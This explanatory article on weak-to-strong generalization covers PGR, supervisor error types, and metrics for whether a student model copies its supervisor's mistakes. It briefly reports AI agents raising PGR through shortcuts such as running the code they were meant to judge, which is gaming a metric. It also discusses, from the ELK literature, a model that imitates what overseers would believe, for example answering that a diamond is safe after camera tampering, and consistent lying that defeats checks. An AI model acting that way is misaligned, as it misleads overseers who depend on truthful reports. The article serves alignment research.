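# Whether stronger or combined supervisors make a student model copy fewer of their mistakes

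## The setup: a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable machine-learning model, trained on a less capable model's answers, to become more accurate than that weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), along with an experiment that most later work reuses. They were worried about human oversight. Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. If a model that programs better than they do wrote a million lines of intricate code, they often couldn't judge it reliably, and some of their ratings would be wrong.

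That situation is hard to study directly, because an experimenter who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones cannot score the result. Burns and colleagues replaced the human rater with a small language model and kept the correct answers for scoring. Below, the supervisor is the person, model or group of models that supplies the labels, and the student is the more capable model that trains on them. The ground truth is the set of correct labels, which the experimenter knows and withholds from the student.

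### The procedure

Take a benchmark of science questions with known answers. Burns and colleagues turned 22 such language datasets into yes-or-no tasks, so that a multiple-choice question becomes several question-and-answer pairs, each either correct or incorrect. They split each dataset in half, kept questions with a shared premise on the same side, and held a separate test set. The experiment then runs as follows:

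1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, using ground truth. This is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the second half, which it has never seen. Its labels are probabilities, and some of them point the wrong way.
3. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the second half, using only the supervisor's labels. This is the student.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the larger model on ground truth instead. This is the ceiling model.
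5. Score all three on the test set against ground truth.

Step 2 needs fresh data because a supervisor's labels on its own training questions would be unrealistically good. Step 4 separates the effect of bad labels from the student's own limits. If the ceiling model also fails a question, the supervisor's labels may not have caused the student's failure.

The rule for when to stop training can spoil the comparison. Burns and colleagues stopped training their language-task students when accuracy on held-out *supervisor* labels was highest. Choosing the stopping point by accuracy on ground truth would have inflated the median result by about 10 percentage points of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. It would also have been a form of cheating, because nobody would have ground truth in the situation the experiment represents.

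Step 3 rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels, so it would seem to produce a copy of the supervisor. The hope is that the student already has most of what it needs from pretraining, and the labels only have to point it at the right task. There is decent evidence that pretraining matters. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the experiment on hundreds of intermediate checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, and found that students began to beat their supervisors only once pretraining had gone far enough. In their mathematical model, a large network without pretraining does worse than the supervisor even when it trains on ground truth, while a pretrained one improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias.

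The supervisor may also contribute knowledge that the student lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and end at 75%. It attributes this to complementary knowledge, meaning that the two models start out knowing different things and the student ends up with some of both.

### Performance gap recovered

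The standard score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 70% of the test questions right, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so its PGR is 50%. PGR is 100% if the student matches the ceiling model, 0% if it copies the supervisor perfectly, and negative if it does worse than the supervisor.

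PGR is a relative measure, so it can rank students differently from accuracy. In an image-recognition version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old network with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two stronger ones. The first student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 58%. The second was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only about 42%.

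The formula also doesn't work when there is no gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. The open-source research group EleutherAI had to set aside four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling model all scored almost perfectly on them.

Some published "recovery" figures use a different baseline from PGR. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter student on a much smaller model's answers to general-knowledge questions. The supervisor scored 52.6%, the student 86.0% and the ceiling model 87.0%, which gives a PGR of 97%. But the student scored 79.4% before any fine-tuning, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from that score, which gives 87%. Both figures are correct, but someone comparing two papers should check which baseline each one uses. Neither figure depends on which questions the student gets wrong,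 so two students with the same PGR can share very different numbers of mistakes with their supervisors.

### The first results

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. In naive training, their simplest condition, the student fits the supervisor's labels with nothing added to discourage copying. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained this way on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. The share recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels, raised PGR to nearly 80% on the same tasks.

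Naive training worked much less well for reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and the human-feedback pipeline uses it in place of a human rater. Naive training recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor and student were similar in size. This result is concerning because reward modelling is the task closest to the problem that motivated the work.

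Later work has confirmed the effect and shown that it varies. EleutherAI trained a Llama 3 student with 8 billion parameters on labels from a supervisor with half a billion, and found a PGR above zero on all 21 datasets where a positive PGR was possible. Preference data was harder at first. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues got a PGR of only 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods by hand, but a team of AI agents then found a method that reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and partly on coding (0.47), but a trial on the production model Claude Sonnet 4 gave no gain distinguishable from noise.

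### Three kinds of mistake

How much a supervisor's mistakes harm the student's performance depends on the kind of mistake. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the well-known example of telling cows from camels in photographs, when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts.

Suppose a woman labels ten thousand of these photographs. She sometimes presses the wrong key, which causes random mistakes that nothing in the photograph predicts. She also habitually judges by the background, so she labels every cow on a beach "camel". These mistakes are systematic, and anyone who studied enough of her labels could predict them.

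Suppose other labellers of similar skill label the beach cow correctly, and so does the ceiling model. The mistake is then a *supervisor-specific error*, meaning a systematic mistake that one supervisor makes but comparable supervisors and the ceiling model do not. If a cow is so deep in fog that all the labellers and the ceiling model mistake it for a camel, the error is still systematic but not supervisor-specific.

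This distinction helps an experimenter identify which mistakes the student copied. If the student calls the foggy cow a camel, it may well have made that mistake on its own, since the same model also makes it when trained on correct labels. But the supervisor's labels are the likely source if the student calls the beach cow a camel.

More labels help against a supervisor's random mistakes, which average out, but do little against systematic mistakes, which recur as labels are added. In the mathematical model of Liu and colleagues, a student with enough labels always beats its supervisor if atypical photographs are equally common in the data the supervisor learned from and the data it labels. If the two proportions differ, the student can fail to beat its supervisor however many labels it gets. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*,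 report a similar failure in practice. They found that when the data shifts between training and use, naive training often leaves the student worse than its supervisors.

How good a student will be depends on the student itself as well as on its supervisor's accuracy. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show for a simple class of learners that a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student has an error of 3 when trained on one set and 6 when trained on the other.

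### Imitating the supervisor or reporting the truth

A student could learn from the woman's labels to give the answers she would give, including her mistakes about cows on beaches (*supervisor imitation*). Or it could learn to answer with what its own knowledge implies about the animal, using her labels as little more than a hint that the task is to tell cows from camels (*truth reporting*).

The theoretical literature's names for these come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond while a person watches through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. When asked whether the diamond is there, a "human simulator" answers yes, because a person watching the screen would believe it is. A "direct translator" answers no, because the system's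 own prediction of the camera image depended on the tampering.

Training may not distinguish the imitator from the truth reporter. They give the same answer whenever the person is right, so they fit those labels equally well. When the person is wrong, the imitator fits the label better because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues conclude that any human mistake in the training labels favours the imitator.

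EleutherAI offers a way to think about why a student can beat its supervisor. The labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but pretraining has made the truth more natural for the student to learn. With limited training, the student can therefore learn the truth instead of the rules of thumb. This also suggests that imitating the supervisor and reporting the truth are extremes, and a real student could do the first on some inputs and the second on others.

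Today's experiments may understate how readily students imitate their supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that their students were not specifically trained to predict the outputs of small language models, whereas a model pretrained on human writing has been trained extensively to predict people and so might copy a human supervisor much more easily. They also note that pretraining data probably contained many of the benchmark questions in some form, which would make the right answers easier to draw out than knowledge no human has written down.

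### Strengthening the supervisor

If the supervisor's mistakes are the problem, an obvious remedy is a more accurate supervisor. An experimenter can give the supervisor help from AI, such as a model that criticises the answers under review, or pool several supervisors in the hope that the majority will outvote one member's unusual mistakes. Another method, called bootstrapping, trains a series of models of intermediate size, each on labels from the one before. Burns and colleagues had some success with it on chess puzzles.

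Suppose one of these methods raises the supervisor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, and a student trained on the new labels improves from 80% to 86%. That gain may be enough for some purposes, but it doesn't show whether the student has stopped copying its supervisor or is copying a better one. Christiano and colleagues argued that when a human supervisor has AI assistance, a model could learn to simulate the assisted human, and would then go wrong wherever the truth was beyond even that person's understanding.

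## Two explanations for a student that improves when its supervisor does

A student could improve under a stronger supervisor because it reports the truth or because it imitates the supervisor better. There are good arguments for both explanations, mostly from theoretical work in 2021 and 2022. In these arguments, training selects between two programs, one that reports the truth and one that imitates the supervisor. It tends to favour the program that fits the labels better, and also the one that takes fewer parameters to specify or less computation to run. Strengthening the supervisor changes both how well each program fits the labels and how many parameters or how much computation it needs.

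### The cost of simulating a better supervisor

The main argument for truth reporting is that it takes the student less work than imitation. A student that imitates the woman who labels photographs has to predict what she would notice and what she would conclude from it, while one that reports the truth only has to put into words what it has already concluded about the animal. If the woman is given an AI critic, imitating her also requires predicting the critic's comments and her response to them, but reporting the truth takes no more work than before.

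Christiano and colleagues examined this idea by asking what would happen if training penalised computation time. They modelled the student's knowledge as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and gave the human supervisor a different net. The imitator has to do inference across the supervisor's whole net to answer even one question about the guarded diamond. The truth reporter looks up what the system has already inferred and translates it into the supervisor's terms.

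The truth reporter's translation takes more computation as the student's net grows. If the net has 10 trillion variables, answering almost any question might involve looking at a great many of them. So if simulating a person took a fixed amount of computation, a large enough student would need less computation to simulate than to translate. But the amount may not be fixed, because an imitator that tries to infer everything a person could infer has to solve some very hard problems. The truth reporter can also reuse work the student has already done to make its predictions, and the computation this saves could grow with the student.

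The saving only matters if the training data contain hard enough inference problems. If the student can easily reproduce a person's reasoning about every training example, simulation again takes a fixed amount of computation, and training favors it in a large student. Difficulty alone isn't enough, because a problem like reading an encrypted message would stump the truth reporter too. In useful examples, the student has already worked out the answer for its own purposes, and an imitator would need a lot of computation to derive it again. Even then, translation has to save more time than any shortcut the imitator could use. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone might build such a dataset, and they found this approach more promising than the others they had tried.

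They also describe a shortcut that favours imitation, because predicting what a person will believe can take less computation than predicting what will happen. In their example, a robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, it is certain that a person watching will see nothing wrong, but not yet that he will take the diamond. A student under pressure to answer quickly could stop reasoning at that point and answer that the diamond is safe.

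The idea of using a stronger supervisor to discourage imitation is slightly older. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Christiano, 2021) describes two ways of producing labels. In the simple process, a person answers the question. The complex process uses camera footage, many people's answers and help from machine-learning systems to find cases where the simple process went wrong. A student that imitates the simple process will fail on those cases, while one that imitates the complex process will pass. But Christiano expects the second student to be a longer program, because a model can't easily represent another model as large as itself. If the supervisor's assistants are as capable as the student, the student may have to work out how several copies of itself would play a game against each other.

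In his example, a program that imitates the simple process takes 1,000 bits to specify, one that imitates the complex process takes 2,000, and one that reports the truth takes 10,000, because it has to spell out what words mean in terms of the student's own knowledge. With these numbers, strengthening the supervisor rules out the 1,000-bit program, but the next shortest is the 2,000-bit imitator rather than the truth reporter.

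Christiano therefore adds another step to try to offset the 10,000 bits. The student's knowledge of the world has to include a model of how people use language. Suppose the student first specifies the truth reporter (10,000 bits) and a simple imitator (1,000 bits), and then considers only models of people on which the two agree across a set of carefully checked questions. This excludes so many possible models that describing the right one takes about 10,000 fewer bits. The net addition is about 1,000 bits, compared with 2,000 for a student that imitates the complex process.

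That margin depends on what Christiano calls a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions". His biggest worry is that imitating even an unaided person efficiently might require equally complex tricks, in which case the stronger supervisor would be only slightly harder to simulate. A follow-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, found several ways for an imitator to achieve comparable efficiency gains, and offered no satisfactory fix for some of the problems it raised. It also points out that a student that learns the meaning of language from its model of people could copy their biases too.

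Similarly, Leike argues in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that each extra consistency check raises the capability a model needs to lie without contradicting itself, so enough checks might put consistent lying beyond its reach. Christiano and colleagues are less hopeful. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, and that it may stay easy because it depends mostly on knowing what a person can check.

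### Mistakes in the labels, and how many labels there are

Under the imitation explanation, the student learns to copy its supervisor because copying fits the supervisor's wrong labels better than answering correctly does. Christiano's 2021 post adds that even a small advantage in fit will lead the student to imitate if the dataset is large enough.

A rough calculation shows how. Suppose truth reporting starts with an advantage of 1,000 bits, the margin in Christiano's example. The labels are yes-or-no answers, and 5% of them are wrong in a pattern that the student could learn. An imitator that has learned the pattern predicts every label. A truth reporter doesn't know which labels will be wrong, so the best it can do is to hold each answer with 95% confidence. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, its average loss per label, in bits, is

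$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

At 5% this comes to 0.29 bits per label, so the truth reporter's 1,000-bit advantage is gone after about 3,500 labels. If a strengthened supervisor makes such mistakes only 1% of the time, the advantage lasts for about 12,400 labels. Neural networks don't literally count bits, so these figures don't predict how many labels a real experiment can use. But they suggest that even with a better supervisor, imitation eventually takes fewer bits, though only after more labels.

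In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh suggests adding noise to an AI-assisted supervisor's labels, in the hope that the student learns something more robust than a simulation of that supervisor. In the calculation above, flipping one label in five at random would move the crossover from 3,500 labels to about 18,000. Again, this only delays the crossover, and the noise would also make the truth slower to learn.

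Imitating a supervisor's mistakes helps a student only when they are *learnable errors*, meaning that they follow a pattern the student can predict from the input. Christiano's example is a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses a hidden one. If the student doesn't detect the chair either, the wrong count doesn't push it towards imitation. AI help is therefore most useful when it removes mistakes that the student could have recognised.

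A defender of truth reporting can therefore reply that if a student leans towards the truth when its labels are perfect, it should tolerate a few mistakes in them. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if 10,000 labels are enough to train a truth reporter, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is safe. They think people can achieve very low rates by judging only the cases they are confident about, after an AI critic has pointed out how they might be wrong. On this view, AI help could turn an imitator into a truth reporter by removing the mistakes that made imitation worthwhile. But the reply assumes that the student leans towards the truth to begin with.

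### An imitator that reasons better than its supervisor

Christiano and colleagues argue that a student might learn to imitate its supervisor even if every label were correct. Suppose a person operates the diamond's security system, tries to fool an observer who watches through the camera, and then labels what really happened. The camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them. The observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with anything. A student that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, so training on the operator's more accurate labels penalizes imitation.

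However, those labels don't count against a student that imitates an *ideal* observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This student makes the best inference it can from the video using only concepts that people have. It misses the operator's trick only when the system itself failed to predict it, and then a truth reporter would also be wrong. The student and the truth reporter differ later, when an AI system tampers with the camera using a fact about transistors that no person knows. The ideal observer has no concept for what happened and answers that the diamond is safe.

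AI help extends this boundary. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that the assistants are honest and can do science for people, who then understand far more than before. The imitator makes the best inference it can within this broader understanding. It still goes wrong wherever the student has learned something that the assistants couldn't have explained with a similar amount of computation. There may be plenty of such knowledge, because training a network to predict how a protein folds could take much less computation than training one to explain why it folds that way.

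Combining supervisors has a similar effect. Christiano and colleagues treat the knowledge of supervisors who understand different things as one combined picture, and they don't think this changes the basic argument.

A student can therefore beat its supervisor and still be an imitator. If it imitated an idealised version of the woman with the photographs, one who never pressed the wrong key or got tired, it would be more accurate than she is but would still share every gap in her understanding.

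### A sequence of better overseers

One response is to train the student on labels from a series of supervisors, each more careful than the last, so that it might extrapolate the trend. The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), received several proposals of this kind when it offered prizes for new ideas in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* describe a sequence of overseers H(1), H(2), H(3) and so on, whose judgments become correct far enough along the sequence. The student trains on H(1) to H(N), and the hope is that it generalises to the truth.

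Suppose H(n) is the woman's judgment after looking at a photograph for n minutes, and the student trains on H(1) to H(5). One photograph shows a cow with a camel's hump edited onto it, and she would need an hour to find the join. The student might learn H(10), the judgment she would reach in ten minutes. It would then be more accurate than any of its supervisors, and an experimenter could easily take this for success. But it would label the edited cow a camel, even if its own processing of the image had detected the join.

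In general, the student may learn H(M) for some M greater than N, and so overlook whatever H(M) overlooks. The Alignment Research Center objects that if simulating H(M) is simpler and faster than reporting the truth, nothing in training favours reporting the truth.

An experimenter could try to prevent this by tagging each label with the overseer that produced it. The student that has learned H(10) would then do badly, because it wouldn't reproduce the hasty mistakes in the labels tagged "one minute". But training on these labels still rewards the student for imitation, because it has to learn how the woman's answers, including her mistakes, change with viewing time. The experimenter might then ask for the answer tagged "one million minutes", hoping to get the truth. But nobody has ever looked at a photograph for almost two years, so the student has to guess what such a tag would mean if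 it appeared in the data. The likeliest explanation might be a typing error, in which case the student would predict the label that goes with a mistyped tag.

The Alignment Research Center concedes that a simulator of the strengthened supervisor may not be a practical program. That supervisor is the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps people train another, and so on. Simulating it could be too slow or too complex. The supervisor could also answer every question correctly, in which case imitating it would do no harm. Anyone relying on the simulator being impractical would need a new argument for why it is complex, and a way to ensure that "this complexity matters for predicting the training data".

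Christiano's point that models can't easily simulate their equals partly explains why a supervisor with AI help is more complex to imitate. How much that complexity discourages imitation depends on how often the help changes a label. If an AI critic changes only one label in a thousand, a student can ignore the critic, imitate the unaided person, and still fit the labels almost as well, so the difficulty of simulating the critic would do almost nothing to discourage imitation.

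### Why a student might fail to learn its supervisor's mistakes

So far we have assumed that the student can learn the imitator, which is doubtful from a Bayesian point of view. On that view, learning shifts probability among hypotheses the student already has. A larger model seems to contain every smaller one as a special case, but a student can have far more hypotheses than its supervisor without having one that matches the supervisor's behaviour.

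Imitating a supervisor exactly can take much more capability than the supervisor has, just as a computer needs far more power than an old games console to emulate it faithfully. Suppose a supervisor gives a probability of one half to a coin always landing heads and one half to it always landing tails. If it labels each toss separately, its labels look like the tosses of a fair coin. A student could have both of the supervisor's hypotheses and a thousand others, and still lack the hypothesis of a fair coin. Until the student can imitate the supervisor exactly, it may treat the supervisor's mistakes as noise.

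This protection probably wouldn't last, since a much stronger student with unlimited labels should eventually learn the mistakes too. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the existing mathematical explanations for why some students beat their teachers fall into three groups. The student may have more capacity than the teacher, train under heavier or different regularisation (constraints that discourage complicated solutions), or stop training before it has fully learned the teacher's errors. If early stopping is what protects a particular student, longer training would undo the benefit.

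The mathematics of Li and Cai shows how extra capability can work against a student. For a simple linear student with unlimited labels,

$$\text{student's squared error} = \lVert Qf \rVert^2 + \lVert Pe \rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the true function and $e$ is the supervisor's error. $P$ keeps the part of a function that the student can represent, and $Q$ keeps the part that it can't. A more expressive student misses less of the truth, which shrinks the first term, but it inherits more of the supervisor's error, which enlarges the second. Suppose the supervisor's squared error is 10. A small student might miss 3 units of the truth and inherit 2 units of error, for a total of 5. A larger one might miss 1 and inherit 7, for a total of 8. A student that could represent everything would inherit all 10 and be no better than its supervisor.

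A pretrained language model is not a linear student, and its prior knowledge may matter much more than its capacity. But the formula shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without using prior knowledge, because it can't represent some of the supervisor's mistakes.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the woman who calls every cow on a beach a camel now has an AI critic that catches most of these mistakes but misses the ones in photographs taken at dusk. If the student imitates her, it will stop making the mistakes that the critic catches but still call beach cows at dusk camels. If it reports the truth, it will label the cows correctly at dusk too. Either explanation would fit a drop in the old mistakes overall, so telling them apart requires looking at the old mistakes that the strengthened supervisor still makes.

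New mistakes are even more informative. Suppose the critic newly convinces the woman that any animal wearing a halter is a camel. An imitator would learn this mistake from the new labels, but a truth reporter would not. The comparison should use new mistakes that reflect a real misunderstanding, because an imitator of an ideal supervisor might leave out her careless slips.

With more labels, a student that imitates its supervisor should copy more mistakes, because each learnable error adds to the evidence for imitation. A student that reports the truth should still copy few. But enough learnable errors could make a truthful student start imitating, so a rise in copying would show that the student is imitating now, though not that it always was.

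The effect of a more capable student is the hardest to interpret. A stronger student should copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes if students report the truth, because it knows more, but it should copy more of them if students imitate, because it predicts the supervisor better. In the original weak-to-strong experiments, larger students copied fewer mistakes. This favours truth reporting, but we would also expect it if the students were not yet strong enough to imitate well.

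The predictions below are for learnable errors on questions where the student knows the right answer.

| | If the student reports the truth | If the student imitates the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The old supervisor's mistakes | Rare, even where the strengthened supervisor still makes them | Disappear only where the strengthened supervisor has corrected them |
| The strengthened supervisor's new mistakes | The student does not pick them up | The student picks them up |
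| More training labels | Copying stays low, unless learnable errors build up enough to favour imitation | Copying increases |
| A more capable student | Copying decreases | Copying increases once the student is strong enough to model the mistakes |

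## Measuring how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student copies

To test those predictions, an experimenter has to count copied mistakes, because the usual scores don't measure them. A student can become more accurate and recover more of the gap to the ceiling model while repeating a larger share of the mistakes its supervisor still makes.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and the ceiling model gets 90% of them right. Supervisor A gets 70% right, and a student trained on its labels gets 80%. The experimenter then strengthens the supervisor. The result, supervisor B, gets 80% right, and a fresh student trained on B's labels gets 86%. Comparing the answers question by question gives these counts:

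| | Supervisor A and its student | Supervisor B and its student |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 650 | 780 |
| Only the student right | 150 | 80 |
| Only the supervisor right | 50 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 150 | 120 |

### Accuracy and PGR

The stronger supervisor improves both student accuracy and PGR. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, rises from 80% to 86%. PGR rises from (80 − 70)/(90 − 70) = 50% to (86 − 80)/(90 − 80) = 60%.

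But A's student makes 200 mistakes, and both measures would be the same whether it shared none, 150 or all 200 of them with A.

PGR is also unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on an 8-billion-parameter model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The supervisor scored 74.8% and the ceiling model 80.4%, so one more correct answer on the 1,319-question test would raise the student's PGR by about 1.4 percentage points. In their experiments with DeepSeek models, one student had a PGR of 120% on a test of 500 harder problems and 99% on a test of 5,000.

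A high PGR can come from sources other than the supervisor's labels. When Wen and colleagues set AI agents to maximise PGR, the agents found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct. On the coding task, they ran the programs that the student was supposed to judge. Scores obtained in these ways don't measure whether students copy the supervisor's mistakes.

### Agreement

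Agreement is the share of questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{both right} + \text{both wrong in the same way}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Agreement between student and supervisor tends to rise whenever the supervisor improves, because there are more right answers to share. A rise in agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean more copying. In the example, agreement rises from 80% with A to 90% with B, but B's student shares 130 more right answers with its supervisor than A's student did, and 30 fewer mistakes.

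Comparing agreement with the supervisor's accuracy is more informative. A's student can share at most 700 right answers with A, so if they agree on 800 questions, at least 100 of those must be shared mistakes. (The true number is 150.)

Agreement is attractive because measuring it requires no ground truth, but for the same reason it can't show whether the student is more accurate than the supervisor. Li and Cai construct two situations that differ only in the truth. The supervisor's answers are the same in both, as are the student's. In one, the student's squared error is 1 unit higher than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 units lower. Telling the two situations apart requires some correct labels.

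Some theoretical results seem to suggest otherwise. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a family of them with the form

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - (\text{disagreement} - \epsilon)$$

If the residual $\epsilon$ is small, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. These results often assume that the student can represent the truth, which it can't in Li and Cai's example, and they use measures of error such as squared error. For accuracy on yes/no questions, the gain can't exceed the disagreement, because some disagreements are the student's own mistakes. A's student disagrees with A on 200 questions but gains only 100 correct answers, since it is right on 150 of them and wrong on 50.

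In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that a student has to disagree with its supervisor to improve on it, but training on the supervisor's labels reduces disagreement.

### Copy rate and excess copy rate

The copy rate looks only at the questions the supervisor gets wrong:

$$\text{copy rate} = \frac{\text{supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats}}{\text{all the supervisor's mistakes}}$$

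The copy rate is 150/300, or 50%, for A's student and 120/200, or 60%, for B's. So B's student copies fewer mistakes, but at a higher rate. Someone who only wants to use the student may care more about the number, since 120 wrong answers do less damage than 150. The rate is more relevant to whether the student imitates, because it measures how often the student copies its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong.

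Many papers give accuracy and agreement but no copy rate. If the questions are yes/no, a reader can work it out:

$$\text{copy rate} = \frac{1 + \text{agreement} - \text{supervisor accuracy} - \text{student accuracy}}{2\,(1 - \text{supervisor accuracy})}$$

For B's student, this gives (1 + 0.90 − 0.80 − 0.86)/0.40 = 60%. As a quick check, the copy rate on yes/no questions is above 50% exactly when the student agrees with its supervisor more often than it answers correctly.

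The copy rate includes mistakes that the student would have made anyway. The excess copy rate removes these by subtracting the share that the ceiling model makes too:

$$\text{excess copy rate} = \text{copy rate} - \frac{\text{supervisor's mistakes that the ceiling model also makes}}{\text{all the supervisor's mistakes}}$$

If the ceiling model makes 75 of A's mistakes (25%) and 60 of B's (30%), excess copying rises from 50 − 25 = 25 percentage points with A to 60 − 30 = 30 with B.

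The excess copy rate is a difference between two totals, so it can hide changes in opposite directions. If a student copies ten of its supervisor's mistakes that the ceiling model avoids, but corrects ten that the ceiling model also makes, its excess copy rate is zero. It therefore helps to report the copy rate separately for the mistakes that the ceiling model avoids. If each student in the example makes all the mistakes that its supervisor and the ceiling model share, A's student copies 75 of A's other 225 mistakes (33%), and B's student copies 60 of B's other 140 (43%).

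The example doesn't establish that B's student imitates more than A's. Suppose B corrects 100 of A's mistakes and makes no new ones. A's student might have copied 30 of those 100 mistakes and 120 of the remaining 200. If B's student also copied 120 of the remaining 200, both students would copy at the same rate, 60%, on those questions. The overall rate would still rise from 50% to 60%, only because B corrected mistakes that A's student mostly didn't copy. Comparing both students on the questions that both supervisors get wrong solves this problem, but subtracting the ceiling model's mistakes doesn't.

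### Yes/no questions and chance agreement

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so when the student and the supervisor are both wrong, they always agree, even if their mistakes are unrelated. This inflates the copy rate. Suppose the questions had four options instead, and A's student was still wrong on 150 of the 300 questions A got wrong, but spread those 150 answers evenly over the three wrong options. It would match A's answer on only 50 of them, so its copy rate would be 17% rather than 50%. In practice, some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the student would probably match A more often than that. But weak-to-strong experiments often convert multiple-choice questions to yes/no, which removes the information about whether both models would have chosen the same wrong option.

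Accurate models also agree a lot by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of yes/no questions: 81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong. A measure called error consistency, first used to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from unrelated models with the same accuracies. A $k$ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap. For A and its student, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so $k$ is (0.80 − 0.62)/0.38 = 0.47. For B and its student, $k$ is 0.65.

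Goel, Strüber and colleagues, who wrote *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found two faults in error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as an agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. One model might give "yes" a probability of 51% and another 49%, and error consistency would treat them as simply disagreeing. Their replacement, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula for $k$ but changes both of its ingredients:

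$$c_{\text{obs}} = \operatorname{mean}_x \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\cdot \operatorname{mean}_x \frac{1}{n_x - 1}$$

The first is the chance that the two models would give the same answer to a question $x$ if each picked an option $o$ at random according to its own probabilities. In the second, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and $n_x$ is the number of options. The last factor assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly. CAPA is the same as error consistency on yes/no questions if only the final answers are available.

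Goel and colleagues found that the less the student's and supervisor's mistakes overlapped on a task before the student trained on the supervisor's labels, the more the student improved (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflected differences in accuracy between the two models, and controlling for those differences reduced it to −0.35.

Correcting for chance doesn't account for some questions being hard for almost every model, so two models can share many mistakes without either having seen the other's labels. In the example, the ceiling model has an error consistency of 0.26 with A and 0.31 with B, though it trained on neither one's labels. A student's overlap with its supervisor therefore means little unless it is compared with the ceiling model's overlap with the same supervisor.

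The full set of scores for the two students is:

| | A's student | B's student |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 86% |
| PGR | 50% | 60% |
| Agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Mistakes copied | 150 | 120 |
| Copy rate | 50% | 60% |
| Excess copy rate | 25 points | 30 points |
| Error consistency with supervisor | 0.47 | 0.65 |

### How much students copy in practice

Goel and colleagues also published figures that can be used to estimate real copy rates. They trained three students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, across 15 yes/no datasets. They used the confidence loss (described below), which discourages copying. When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the students were right 71.9% of the time, so they repeated about 28% of these mistakes. When the ceiling model was also wrong, they repeated about 88%.

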